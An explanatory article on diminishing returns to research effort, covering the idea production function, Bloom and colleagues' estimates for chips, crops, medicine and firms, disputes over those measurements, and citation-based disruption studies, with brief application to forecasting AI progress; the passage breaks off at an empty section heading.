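# Diminishing returns to research effort across scientific fields, and their use in forecasting AI progress

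## How economists model research effort and its results

Diminishing returns to research effort is the tendency of a field of science or technology to need more and more researchers or money to keep improving at the same rate. Economists found this pattern in data from rich countries, where the number of people working on new ideas has multiplied since the 1930s while economic growth has stayed level or slowed. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now use the economists' equations to estimate how long AI can keep improving at its present rate, and what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves.

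In principle, a field that doubles its researchers could advance twice as fast for ever, or it could speed up for some years and then gradually return to its old pace, with only a one-off gain from the extra people. Which of these happens depends on a couple of exponents in the model.

### The idea production function

Most of this work uses an equation that goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was concerned with whole economies. There the output of research is total factor productivity, meaning economic output per unit of labour and capital combined, which economists often use as a measure of technology. Later authors applied the same equation to single technologies such as computer chips and crops. It is an idea production function: it gives the rate of progress in a field from the current research effort and the level the field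 has already reached. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of output, such as corn yield per acre or the number of transistors on a chip. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, so it measures percentage gains per year, not absolute gains. I is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace of growth.

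Economists can measure research effort by the number of researchers or by spending. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Without this correction, measured effort would rise in a field where salaries rose but the number of staff stayed constant.

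The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the growth rate at a given moment depends on research effort. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41, the square root of 2, if λ = 0.5. A value below 1 represents crowding, which occurs when two laboratories run the same experiment, several firms race for one patent, or a field has already hired the most able people and must hire less able ones. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

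Economists have not settled on a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 in their main calculations, a choice best read as a convenient benchmark. They did so partly because less able researchers earn less and so already count for less in a measure based on spending. They also suspect that crowding is worse when a field doubles within a year than when it grows over decades, and they mention that λ could exceed 1 because researchers help each other. According to Erdil and colleagues, however, Sequeira and Neves pooled published estimates in 2020 and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding inputs.

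The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as A rises, an effect that builds more slowly than crowding. If λ = 1 and a field's output has doubled, the field needs twice its former effort to grow at its former rate when β = 1, and between five and six times as much when β = 2.5. This difficulty comes from the discoveries already made, so it would remain if half the researchers left, while crowding would disappear.

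Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) offers one explanation for why past success makes further progress harder. In its model, researchers draw new production techniques at random from a range of possibilities, and a draw counts as an advance only if it beats the best technique so far. If the range stays the same, the hundredth draw has a one in a hundred chance of setting a record, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance. A constant number of draws per year therefore yields fewer and fewer records, and a steady flow of records requires an exponentially growing number of draws. The model also allows knowledge from earlier research to improve the range of possibilities, which can offset some of this slowdown.

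A positive β means that a fixed research staff produces smaller percentage gains as A grows, but its absolute gains can still rise. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that one can write the same equation for the absolute gain per year, which is then proportional to A^(1−β). If β is between 0 and 1, this exponent is positive, so past discoveries help and a fixed staff adds more to A each year than it did the year before. The percentage gain still falls because A grows proportionally faster than the yearly addition to it. The absolute gains shrink only when β is above 1.

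Before Jones, the standard assumption was β = 0. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth indefinitely, and doubling that number permanently doubles the growth rate. A subsidy that permanently enlarged the research workforce would therefore permanently raise the economy's growth rate. Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this "scale effects" prediction. With β above 0, a larger research workforce brings a period of faster growth and a permanently higher level of technology. The long-run growth rate depends on how fast the workforce keeps growing, and so ultimately on population growth.

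### Steady growth and the ratio r

Suppose now that a field's output grows at a constant rate while its research effort also grows at a constant rate. Economists call this a steady path. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, and the increase in I^λ has to cancel the decrease in A^(−β) exactly. I^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort. A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of output. Setting the two equal gives:

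λ × growth rate of I = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

A field's returns to research effort, r, is the growth rate of its output divided by the growth rate of its effort. If effort grows by 5% a year and output by 2%, then r = 2/5 = 0.4. Effort then doubles about every 14 years, and each doubling multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.32.

The appeal of r is that it needs only two growth rates. What those rates cannot do is separate the exponents. A field with λ = 1 and β = 2.5 has r = 0.4, and so does a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.25. As long as effort keeps growing by 5% a year, the two have identical histories. They come apart only when somebody disturbs the effort:

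| | λ = 1, β = 2.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output while effort grows 5% a year | 2% | 2% |
| Growth just after effort suddenly doubles | 4% | 2.8% |
| Eventual gain in the level of output from that doubling | 32% | 32% |
| Time for growth to halve if effort stops growing | 20 years | 40 years |

Real data are often close to this worst case. For the United States economy, Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and the number of researchers. By their rule of thumb, these 67 years of data are about as useful for telling λ and β apart as three uncorrelated observations. The same data can still give a usable estimate of r if research effort drives productivity, but the analyst has to assume that it does.

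Dividing the growth rates also assumes that the field is on or near its steady path. When a young field's effort has just begun to grow quickly and its output growth is still picking up, that output growth is below the rate it will settle at, so the division underestimates r. The division overestimates r in a field that is still slowing down after a burst of hiring. Erdil and colleagues call this division the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. For a chess program, one of their own cases, it gave a value almost three times as high as a fuller statistical fit did.

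### Doubling the effort, and freezing it

The first column of the table answers the opening question for one field, where effort has been growing by 5% a year and output by 2%. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then keeps growing by 5% a year, output growth jumps from 2% to 4%. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After about eight years, output growth has fallen to 3%, losing half of the initial increase. After twenty years it is below 2.5%, and it keeps falling towards 2%. In the long run, output is 32% higher than it would have been without the doubling.

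Freezing the effort is the opposite experiment, and for forecasting it may be the more important one, since no field can expand its workforce faster than the population for ever. With I constant, the equation has an exact solution: A^β rises in a straight line. From this follows the growth rate t years after the freeze, where g₀ is the growth rate at the moment of freezing:

growth rate after t years = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

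For β = 2.5 and g₀ = 2%, the product β × g₀ is 0.05. After 20 years the denominator has reached 2 and growth has fallen to 1%. Growth takes another 40 years to fall to 0.5%. The decline keeps slowing, and output never stops rising. Sixty years after the freeze, however, output is only 1.74 times its starting level, compared with 3.3 times if growth had stayed at 2%.

Once effort stops expanding, growth halves after 1/(β × g₀) years. On a steady path, β × g₀ equals λ times the growth rate of effort, so the halving time depends only on λ and how fast effort had been growing. The faster effort had been growing, the sooner growth halves. With λ = 1, it takes 20 years if effort had been growing by 5% a year, and two years if it had been growing by 50% a year.

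Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to AI. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed level of capability. With a constant number of human researchers and nothing else in the model, the growth rate of efficiency falls toward zero if β is positive, stays constant if β is 0, and rises if β is negative. The case where β is 0 is Romer's, and they call it a knife-edge.

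### The unit of output

An estimate of r depends on how output is measured, and different measures of the same events can give very different values. The estimate changes even if one measure is simply a power of the other. For example, when engineers halve the width and length of a transistor, four times as many fit on a chip. Progress measured by the number of transistors therefore has twice the growth rate of progress measured by how narrow they are. Research effort is the same in both cases, so the first measure gives an r twice as large.

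Measuring research output on a logarithmic scale causes more distortion. Chess is a clear example because players and programs have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. According to figures from Erdil and colleagues, a gain of 100 points for the chess program Stockfish is worth about as much as doubling its computing power. The rating is therefore in effect a logarithm of the program's efficiency.

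An imaginary program gains 100 rating points a year for ten years, rising from 2,000 to 3,000, while the effort behind it grows by 20% a year. If progress is measured by efficiency, it doubles every year, a continuous growth rate of about 70%, and dividing that by the growth in effort gives an r of 3.5. If progress is measured by the rating itself, it grows by half over the ten years, or about 4% a year, and r is 0.2. The same performance therefore shows high returns to effort on the first measure and low returns on the second.

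The second figure is also unstable. One hundred points is 5% of a rating of 2,000 but only 3.3% of 3,000, so the ratio keeps falling as the rating rises. Fitting the idea production function to the rating gives an exact solution of λ = 0 and β = 1, which would mean that effort has no influence, a sign that the unit is badly chosen. For such cases, Erdil and colleagues propose using the version of the measure (the quantity, its logarithm or its exponential) for which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponentially growing output. For the chess program, this rule favours efficiency as the measure. The rule settles many cases, but it depends on a judgement about how the field behaves, so two forecasters who judge differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

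Some critics think the whole literature has made a mistake of this kind. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on the Progress Forum, imagines Bloom and his co-authors applying their method to speed and fuel. In the example, fuel use has risen twentyfold while the change in speed has stayed the same, and the economists conclude that β must be around 3. The criticism has some merit. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount to A every year, β is exactly 1, and the percentage gain per researcher falls only because A has grown. Bloom and his co-authors concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But the use of percentages can only account for values of β up to 1. Jones puts β for the American economy at about 3 (assuming λ = 1), and at that value the absolute gains from a given effort are shrinking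 too.

### Falling research productivity and the size of r

Research productivity is the growth rate of a field's output divided by the field's research effort. It is the most widely quoted statistic in this literature, and it is easy to misread. If output grows at a steady rate while effort rises by 7% a year, research productivity by definition falls by about 7% a year, whether the steady rate is large or small.

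Suppose two fields both expand their research effort by 7% a year, while output grows by 35% a year in one and 2% in the other. Research productivity falls equally fast in both, but r is 5 in the first field and about 0.3 in the second. The first field is close to computer chips as Bloom and colleagues measured them. They likewise explain that research productivity in chips fell steeply, despite a much lower β than in the economy as a whole, because demand for better chips drew in researchers so quickly.

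With λ = 1, research productivity falls as output rises whenever β is above 0, but r is below 1 only when β is above 1. When β is between 0 and 1, ideas get harder to find, but doubling research effort still eventually more than doubles output. If research effort stayed constant in both fields, the growth rate of output would halve in about 14 years in each. By then, output would have risen 32-fold in the first field and about 22% in the second.

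While people do the research, growth is r times the growth of effort, and it fades once effort stops growing, whether r is above or below 1. The value r = 1 becomes important only if the output of research can itself do research, as in forecasts where AI systems take over the work.

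## Industry case studies: more researchers for the same rate of progress

Estimating r for a real field requires good data on both its progress and its research effort, and few fields have both. The best-known collection of such data is in a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues in the *American Economic Review*. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, counts it among the most influential papers of the past decade on the economics of innovation. The study covers computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole United States economy. In almost every case, research effort multiplied while progress continued at the same rate or slowed.

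In each case, Bloom and his co-authors choose a measure of output, such as bushels of corn per acre, and calculate its growth rate. They then add up the spending on research meant to raise that output and adjust it for wages, using the average income of men with a university degree. They calculate research productivity from the growth rate and the adjusted spending.

Bloom and colleagues repeated their main calculations, which use λ = 1, with λ = 3/4. The lower value makes the measured fall in research productivity smaller, but they point out that it does not change how often a field must double its research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

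### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which corresponds to continuous growth of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Some engineers think progress slowed towards the end of this period. If so, research productivity fell further than the study estimates.

To measure research effort, the economists collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research on other products, so the economists used patent records to estimate how much of these companies' spending went to semiconductors. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's estimated research spending in 1971, and leaving out a company that was important in the 1970s would exaggerate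 the later growth in effort. The data therefore include firms that few people now remember, such as Fairchild.

Measured in this way, research effort was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971. Transistor counts grew by about the same 35% a year throughout, so growth per researcher fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level, an average decline of 6.8% a year. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep doubling transistor counts every two years.

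The 18-fold figure depends on which spending counts as semiconductor research. The narrowest definition that covers the whole industry gives an 8-fold decline, and the broadest gives a 26-fold decline. In the published version, Bloom and colleagues also replace transistor counts with total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry, and find that research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13 from 1975 to 2011.

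Intel's spending may distort the results, because its budget is by far the largest in the later years. When only Intel's spending counts as research effort, research productivity falls 347-fold. The blog Nintil therefore considered whether Intel alone had become worse at research. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's processors became six times as fast on a standard test, while Intel's became only 1.5 times as fast.

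But AMD only designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. To isolate the work of fitting more transistors into the same space, Nintil recalculated research effort using only TSMC and the equipment suppliers. Research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, with spending adjusted for either wages or consumer prices. That is roughly 10% a year, faster than the average in the main estimate. With output growing by 35% a year, it implies an r of about 3.3, compared with about 5 in the main estimate. Intel's inefficiency may explain part of the decline in the later years, but research productivity also falls when Intel is excluded.

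### Crops

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year on average. Bloom and colleagues use yield per acre because it is closely tied to seed research, whereas output per farmer would also reflect better tractors.

The narrow measure of research effort covers plant breeding and genetic modification, and the broad one adds research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides. For corn, effort on the narrow measure rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yield growth fell by more than half, so research productivity fell 52-fold. On the broad measure, effort rose about 5-fold and research productivity fell 12-fold.

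Cotton is the only exception in the study's summary table to the decline in research productivity. With crop protection included, research effort rose only 1.7-fold over the forty years, while yields grew faster at the end than at the start, so research productivity rose by 1.3% a year. On the narrow measure it fell by 3.4% a year, so the direction of the change depends on whether crop protection counts as cotton research.

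Bloom and colleagues also argue that it is unlikely that yields grew slowly because farmers moved onto poorer land. They note that the total area planted with some of these crops has shrunk, and that land quality would have had to decline implausibly fast to explain the results. They find the same pattern in data from individual states. Pardey and Alston's *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* documents a substantial slowdown in productivity growth across American farming as a whole.

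### Medicine and Eroom's law

Life expectancy in the United States has risen nearly linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure medical progress in absolute terms, as years of life saved. They multiply the share of deaths due to a disease by the years of life a typical victim loses and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. If a disease causes a fifth of all deaths, each victim loses ten years of life, and its death rate falls by 5%, the gain is 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. Gains against cancer reached about 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990, then declined to about 60 in the 2000s.

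"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses counts of scientific publications to measure research effort on individual diseases, because its authors could not find research budgets for them. A second version counts only reports of clinical trials. For all cancers between 1975 and 2006, publications rose 3.5-fold and trials 14-fold, so research productivity fell by 0.6% a year on the first measure and by about 5% a year on the second. Neither count measures research effort well. A trial with ten thousand patients counts the same as one with fifty, and most researchers would regard a publication as a product of research rather than an input to it.

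In the cancer data, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial to just over one by 2006. A young field may therefore go through a period when discoveries make further discoveries easier, and a trend from that period would be a poor guide to later returns.

Drug development has a longer record. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Their explanations include regulators' growing caution and the need for every new drug to improve on good, cheap existing medicines. Both would raise a β estimated from the data, even if scientists were not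 running out of ideas for drugs.

Bloom and colleagues find a similar decline, with new drug approvals per unit of research effort falling 11-fold from 1970 to 2007, halving about every eleven years. Research productivity then roughly doubled by 2014, leaving a 5-fold decline over the whole period, and 2014 and 2015 were among the years with the most approvals. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) likewise reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* that the long decline had ended around 2010.

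It is harder to tell whether drug research itself has become easier. Approval counts treat a drug that helps a few hundred patients the same as one that helps millions, and only two or three of the new drugs in a typical year become commercial successes. But the reversal shows that a decline lasting half a century can stop. An extrapolation of Eroom's law from 2007 would have been too pessimistic within a few years.

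### Firms in the United States, Germany and China

Chips, crops and drugs might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also examined companies listed on American stock exchanges. They treated growth in a firm's sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of successful research, and compared it with the firm's research budget. Among the 469 firms whose sales they could follow for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell 9-fold, or 11% a year. Productivity rose in about 12% of these firms and stayed roughly constant in only 4%.

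Sales are a crude measure of ideas because a firm can grow by taking customers from a competitor, and a young company usually grows more slowly as it matures, regardless of its research. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. Relaxing that rule reduced the decline only slightly, to between 9% and 10% a year.

The published article adds census records on American manufacturing firms, in which Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity falls by about 8% a year, or 6% when they count scientists directly. The second figure doesn't require converting research spending into a number of researchers, so the wage correction alone cannot explain the decline.

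Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and, as Nintil reports, found the same pattern. Their data have the usual weaknesses of sales figures, but the results make it unlikely that the cause is specific to the United States, such as its regulators or universities.

### Chips compared with the whole economy

Falling research productivity in every existing product need not slow the economy if inventors keep creating new kinds of products, as they did with electricity and then semiconductors. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity for the United States as a whole. They measured output by total factor productivity, and effort by spending on research and on software, books and films. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, a little over 5% a year. Most of the fall comes from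 the growth in effort, while slower growth in total factor productivity contributes less than a factor of two.

The case studies help address a weakness in the national figure. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product has a constant research staff, and research on it could be as productive as ever even though the national ratio falls. In the data for chips and most crops, however, research effort on a single product multiplied without speeding up progress. It is still possible that all the additional researchers are improving existing products, while a constant number invent new ones as successfully as ever. Bloom and his co-authors consider this unlikely, because it would mean that firms had not expanded the one kind of research that was not getting harder.

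The table gives the study's estimates, with r added as 1/β.

| Case | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
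| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Wheat, seed research only | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | rising | −0.9 | none |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | not estimated | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial, 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | not estimated | – |
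| Breast cancer, per clinical trial, 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 | not estimated | – |
| Firms, by sales, three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by market value | −9.2% | 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, by employment | −14.5% | 5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Firms, by sales per worker | −4.5% | 15 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Chips and the whole economy have similar values in the first two columns of figures. Research productivity halves every 10 years for chips and every 13 years for the economy. But r is about 5 for chips and 0.29 for the economy, so doubling research effort eventually multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 32 but raises the economy's productivity by only 22%.

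The difference comes mainly from r, not from the faster growth of research on chips. If effort on chips had grown by only 4.3% a year, as it did in the whole economy, an r of 5 would still have given growth of more than 20% a year in transistor counts. If effort in the whole economy had instead grown as fast as it did in chips, productivity growth would have settled at about 2%. A forecast for a new technology would therefore depend heavily on whether that technology was more like chips or the whole economy.

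Both values of r are approximate. Measuring chips by how narrow their transistors are would halve the value for chips to about 2.5, still more than eight times the value for the economy. Dividing the economy's 1.5% output growth by its 4.3% growth in research effort gives an r of about 0.35. The study's β implies a lower value because it treats the slowdown in productivity growth as a further sign of difficulty. The values near 1 for firms are less reliable than either, because part of a firm's growth comes from taking business from other firms, not from technology.

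### Disputes about the measurements

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that Bloom et al. change their definition of an idea from case to case. An idea brings a percentage improvement in chips or crops, but a fixed number of years of life in medicine. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues recalculated research productivity for chips, assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The yearly gain in transistors per chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers, so on this definition research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

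We would expect both this rise and the 18-fold fall if β is 0.2, since they describe the same events in absolute and percentage terms. The choice of definition matters much less for crops. Guzey and colleagues themselves observe that yields have risen in a roughly straight line, so the yearly gain in bushels of corn per acre stayed about the same while research effort on seeds rose 23-fold. Even in absolute terms, each researcher achieved roughly one twentieth as much as before.

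Critics also object that the method guarantees its result, because if economists choose units in which progress has been steady, research productivity must fall exactly as fast as effort rises. This is partly true, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from the contrast between trendless output growth and rising research effort. But the contrast is real. Research effort in their cases typically doubles every 10 to 15 years. As they reply to critics of their output measures, research productivity could be constant only if the true growth rate of output had also doubled that often. Underestimating growth by one percentage point every year would not hide such an acceleration.

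The choice of cases may also make high values of r look rarer than they are, because it leaves out solar panels and genome sequencing, which have improved very quickly. Bloom and colleagues considered both, along with the internal combustion engine, aircraft speed and the price of light, but could not measure the research behind any of them. Light, for example, became cheaper partly because of electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which came from different kinds of research.

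Guzey and colleagues call the case studies irrelevant to whether ideas in general are getting harder to find. They quote an interview in which Nicholas Bloom says that individual areas obviously slow down and that the question is whether enough new fields appear. Only the national data can help answer that question. But someone forecasting a single technology will learn more from the case studies of chips or corn than from an average over the whole economy.

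Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages to correct for differences in researchers' ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2023), as summarised by Erdil and colleagues, doubt that this is enough to account for the lower productivity of a growing field's newest recruits. The correction works only where pay follows ability, which is more plausible in the chip industry than in universities, where Nintil notes that a mediocre scientist may earn as much as an excellent one.

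If pay does not follow ability, true effort has grown more slowly than measured effort, and r is higher than the table's estimates. If weaker recruits account for half of the measured growth in the economy's research effort, the direct estimate of r doubles from 0.35 to 0.7, which is still below 1. But for weaker recruits to explain the whole decline in research productivity in chips, the average researcher of 2014 would have to be only one eighteenth as able as the average researcher of 1971, which is hard to believe.

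Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that the national figures show research becoming less productive. They tracked the patents of American firms over more than four decades and found that patents per researcher had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth had stayed fairly stable, while the part of growth unrelated to patents had weakened. On this view, economists wrongly blame research for an economic slowdown that has other causes.

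Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas over such a long period because changes in patent law can raise their number without any change in research, as Erdil and colleagues also point out. The argument also doesn't affect the results for chips and crops, because transistor counts and corn yields are physical quantities. It is a stronger objection to the β of 3.4 for the whole economy, because total factor productivity also reflects changes in how well the economy uses its resources. The estimate of r is too low if these changes have slowed growth, since research has then achieved more than the figures suggest, and too high if they have increased growth.

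Even within a single industry, research productivity may fall for reasons other than problems getting harder. Bloom and colleagues mention heavier regulation, and research that established firms do mainly to protect their market position. Some researchers may also have turned to goals that the output measure doesn't capture, such as chips that use less power. All of these raise the estimated β, so a forecaster who applies that β to a field with lighter regulation or different goals may expect too sharp a slowdown.

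The most basic doubt is whether the measures of research effort help explain progress at all. Erdil and colleagues argue that before trusting a measure, one should check that it explains progress better than a model with λ = 0, in which effort has no influence. They report that the available measures often fail this test, which Bloom and his co-authors do not run.

Failing the test does not show that research has no effect. When effort and productivity both rise smoothly for decades, a model that leaves out effort can fit almost as well as one that includes it, even if research causes all the progress. But the failure does mean that these long trends show only that research effort has multiplied without a matching acceleration in progress, not how much slower progress would have been if the number of researchers had stayed the same.

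## Evidence from papers, prizes and inventors' careers

The industry case studies cover a few products, chosen partly because economists could measure them. Records of papers, patents, prizes and careers cover nearly all of science and technology. But while a transistor count measures how well a product performs, a citation or a prize reflects what other scientists noticed and thought important. These records cannot replace A in the idea production function, so they do not yield a value for r. They can still indicate whether the pattern extends beyond industry and what might cause it.

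The simplest record of research is the number of papers published each year, which has grown exponentially. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that breakthroughs have not kept pace, a gap they call the production-progress paradox. Their evidence about breakthroughs comes from earlier studies, so their claim is only as strong as those studies. The number of papers is also a poor measure of research, because universities reward frequent publication and researchers can raise the count by dividing the same work into more papers.

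### Citations in crowded fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that new work displaces old work more slowly in fields that publish more papers, the opposite of what we would expect if more papers meant faster progress. They analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them, divided into 241 subjects.

When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, while the share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to about 20%. The most-cited papers also stay at the top for longer in larger fields. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year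 to 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers and reviewers who cannot keep up with new work judge it by its relation to papers they already know, which encourages authors to present their work as an extension of famous papers. New ideas also compete for attention, so none spreads through the whole field. Even experienced researchers cite the famous papers more as their field grows.

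The same study uses a disruption index, which depends on whether later authors still cite a paper's predecessors. It counts the later papers that cite only the new paper (F), those that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references (B), and those that cite only its references (R):

disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A high value suggests that the paper has replaced earlier work, and a negative value suggests that it has made earlier work more useful.

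The table gives Chu and Evans's estimates for fields of different sizes. "Highly disruptive" papers are those in the top 5% of the index across all fields, and the last column is their share multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers per year in the field | Share with an index above 0 | Share highly disruptive | Number highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
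| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of papers were a fair measure of research effort, and the number of highly disruptive papers were a fair measure of progress, λ would be about 0.4. This would be a form of crowding in which researchers compete for readers, even if no two do the same experiment.

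That value is probably too low, because field size affects the index directly. In a large field, more later papers will happen to cite at least one of a paper's references, which raises R and pulls the index towards zero even if the paper is no less original. Larger fields also tend to be older. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether fields settle on a fruitful set of ideas as they mature and then grow because of it. They find that size matters even after allowing for the passage of time, but they cannot rule out other causes.

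A field can also progress rapidly while its most-cited papers stay the same. The same article has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. It describes a method for measuring small quantities of protein, and biologists cite it because they still use the method. Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call molecular biology stagnant.

### The dispute over disruptive papers and patents

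In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tracked the same index over time. They mainly used 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010, counting citations in the five years after each appeared. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it superseded earlier models. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22, because it applied existing theorems that later authors kept citing. The work in both papers was recognized with Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean that a discovery was unimportant.

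The average index fell in every field. Between 1945 and 2010, it fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For patents on drugs and medical technology, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The steepest declines came early, and the average for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

However, Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant. Average disruptiveness fell because the number of other papers and patents grew so much. The case studies show a similar pattern, with a growing research effort producing a steady rate of progress. These findings don't support the idea that breakthroughs are disappearing.

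Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that faulty records cause most of the fall in the average. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the highest possible score of 1. Such records make up a larger share of the older data. Park and his co-authors included 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in their averages, but a bug in the plotting software dropped these papers from the charts of the score distribution. When Holst and colleagues left them out of the averages too, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

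They then looked up the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. On this view, the decline mostly reflects improvements in record-keeping.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply that their critics' data are flawed. Holst and his co-authors drew their sample of papers from SciSciNet, an open database in which records without references are about three times as common as in the original study's data. About 20% of the entries that Park and his co-authors could trace were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used in the original study, and 45 of those had their references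 properly recorded there.

The two groups also disagree about a test that keeps every paper's number of references and citations but randomly shuffles which papers cite which. Holst and colleagues found that the average index falls almost as much in the shuffled data, which suggests that the trend has little to do with what researchers chose to cite. Park and colleagues respond that shuffling largely preserves R, so the two curves are bound to look alike. When they leave R out of the formula, the index still declines in the real data but stays flat in the shuffled data.

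The most useful part of the reply is a new estimate from the original data, using a statistical model that Holst and his co-authors had proposed to correct for records without references. In this model, the index for papers falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues stress that this is a large fall, since most papers score close to zero and a rise of 0.082 would lift a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. But it is less than a quarter of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 that they first reported for the physical and social sciences. The model also corrects for changes in citation habits, so missing references do not account for the whole difference. The decline is probably real, but much smaller than the original charts suggested.

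The patent database starts in 1976, so a patent from 1980 may appear to have few predecessors simply because the older ones are missing. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, especially in information technology, whereas Park and his co-authors had found a nearly constant number. Park and his co-authors also cite several studies that find rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. An average over all of science may therefore be a poor guide to such fields.

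### Comparing Nobel-winning discoveries

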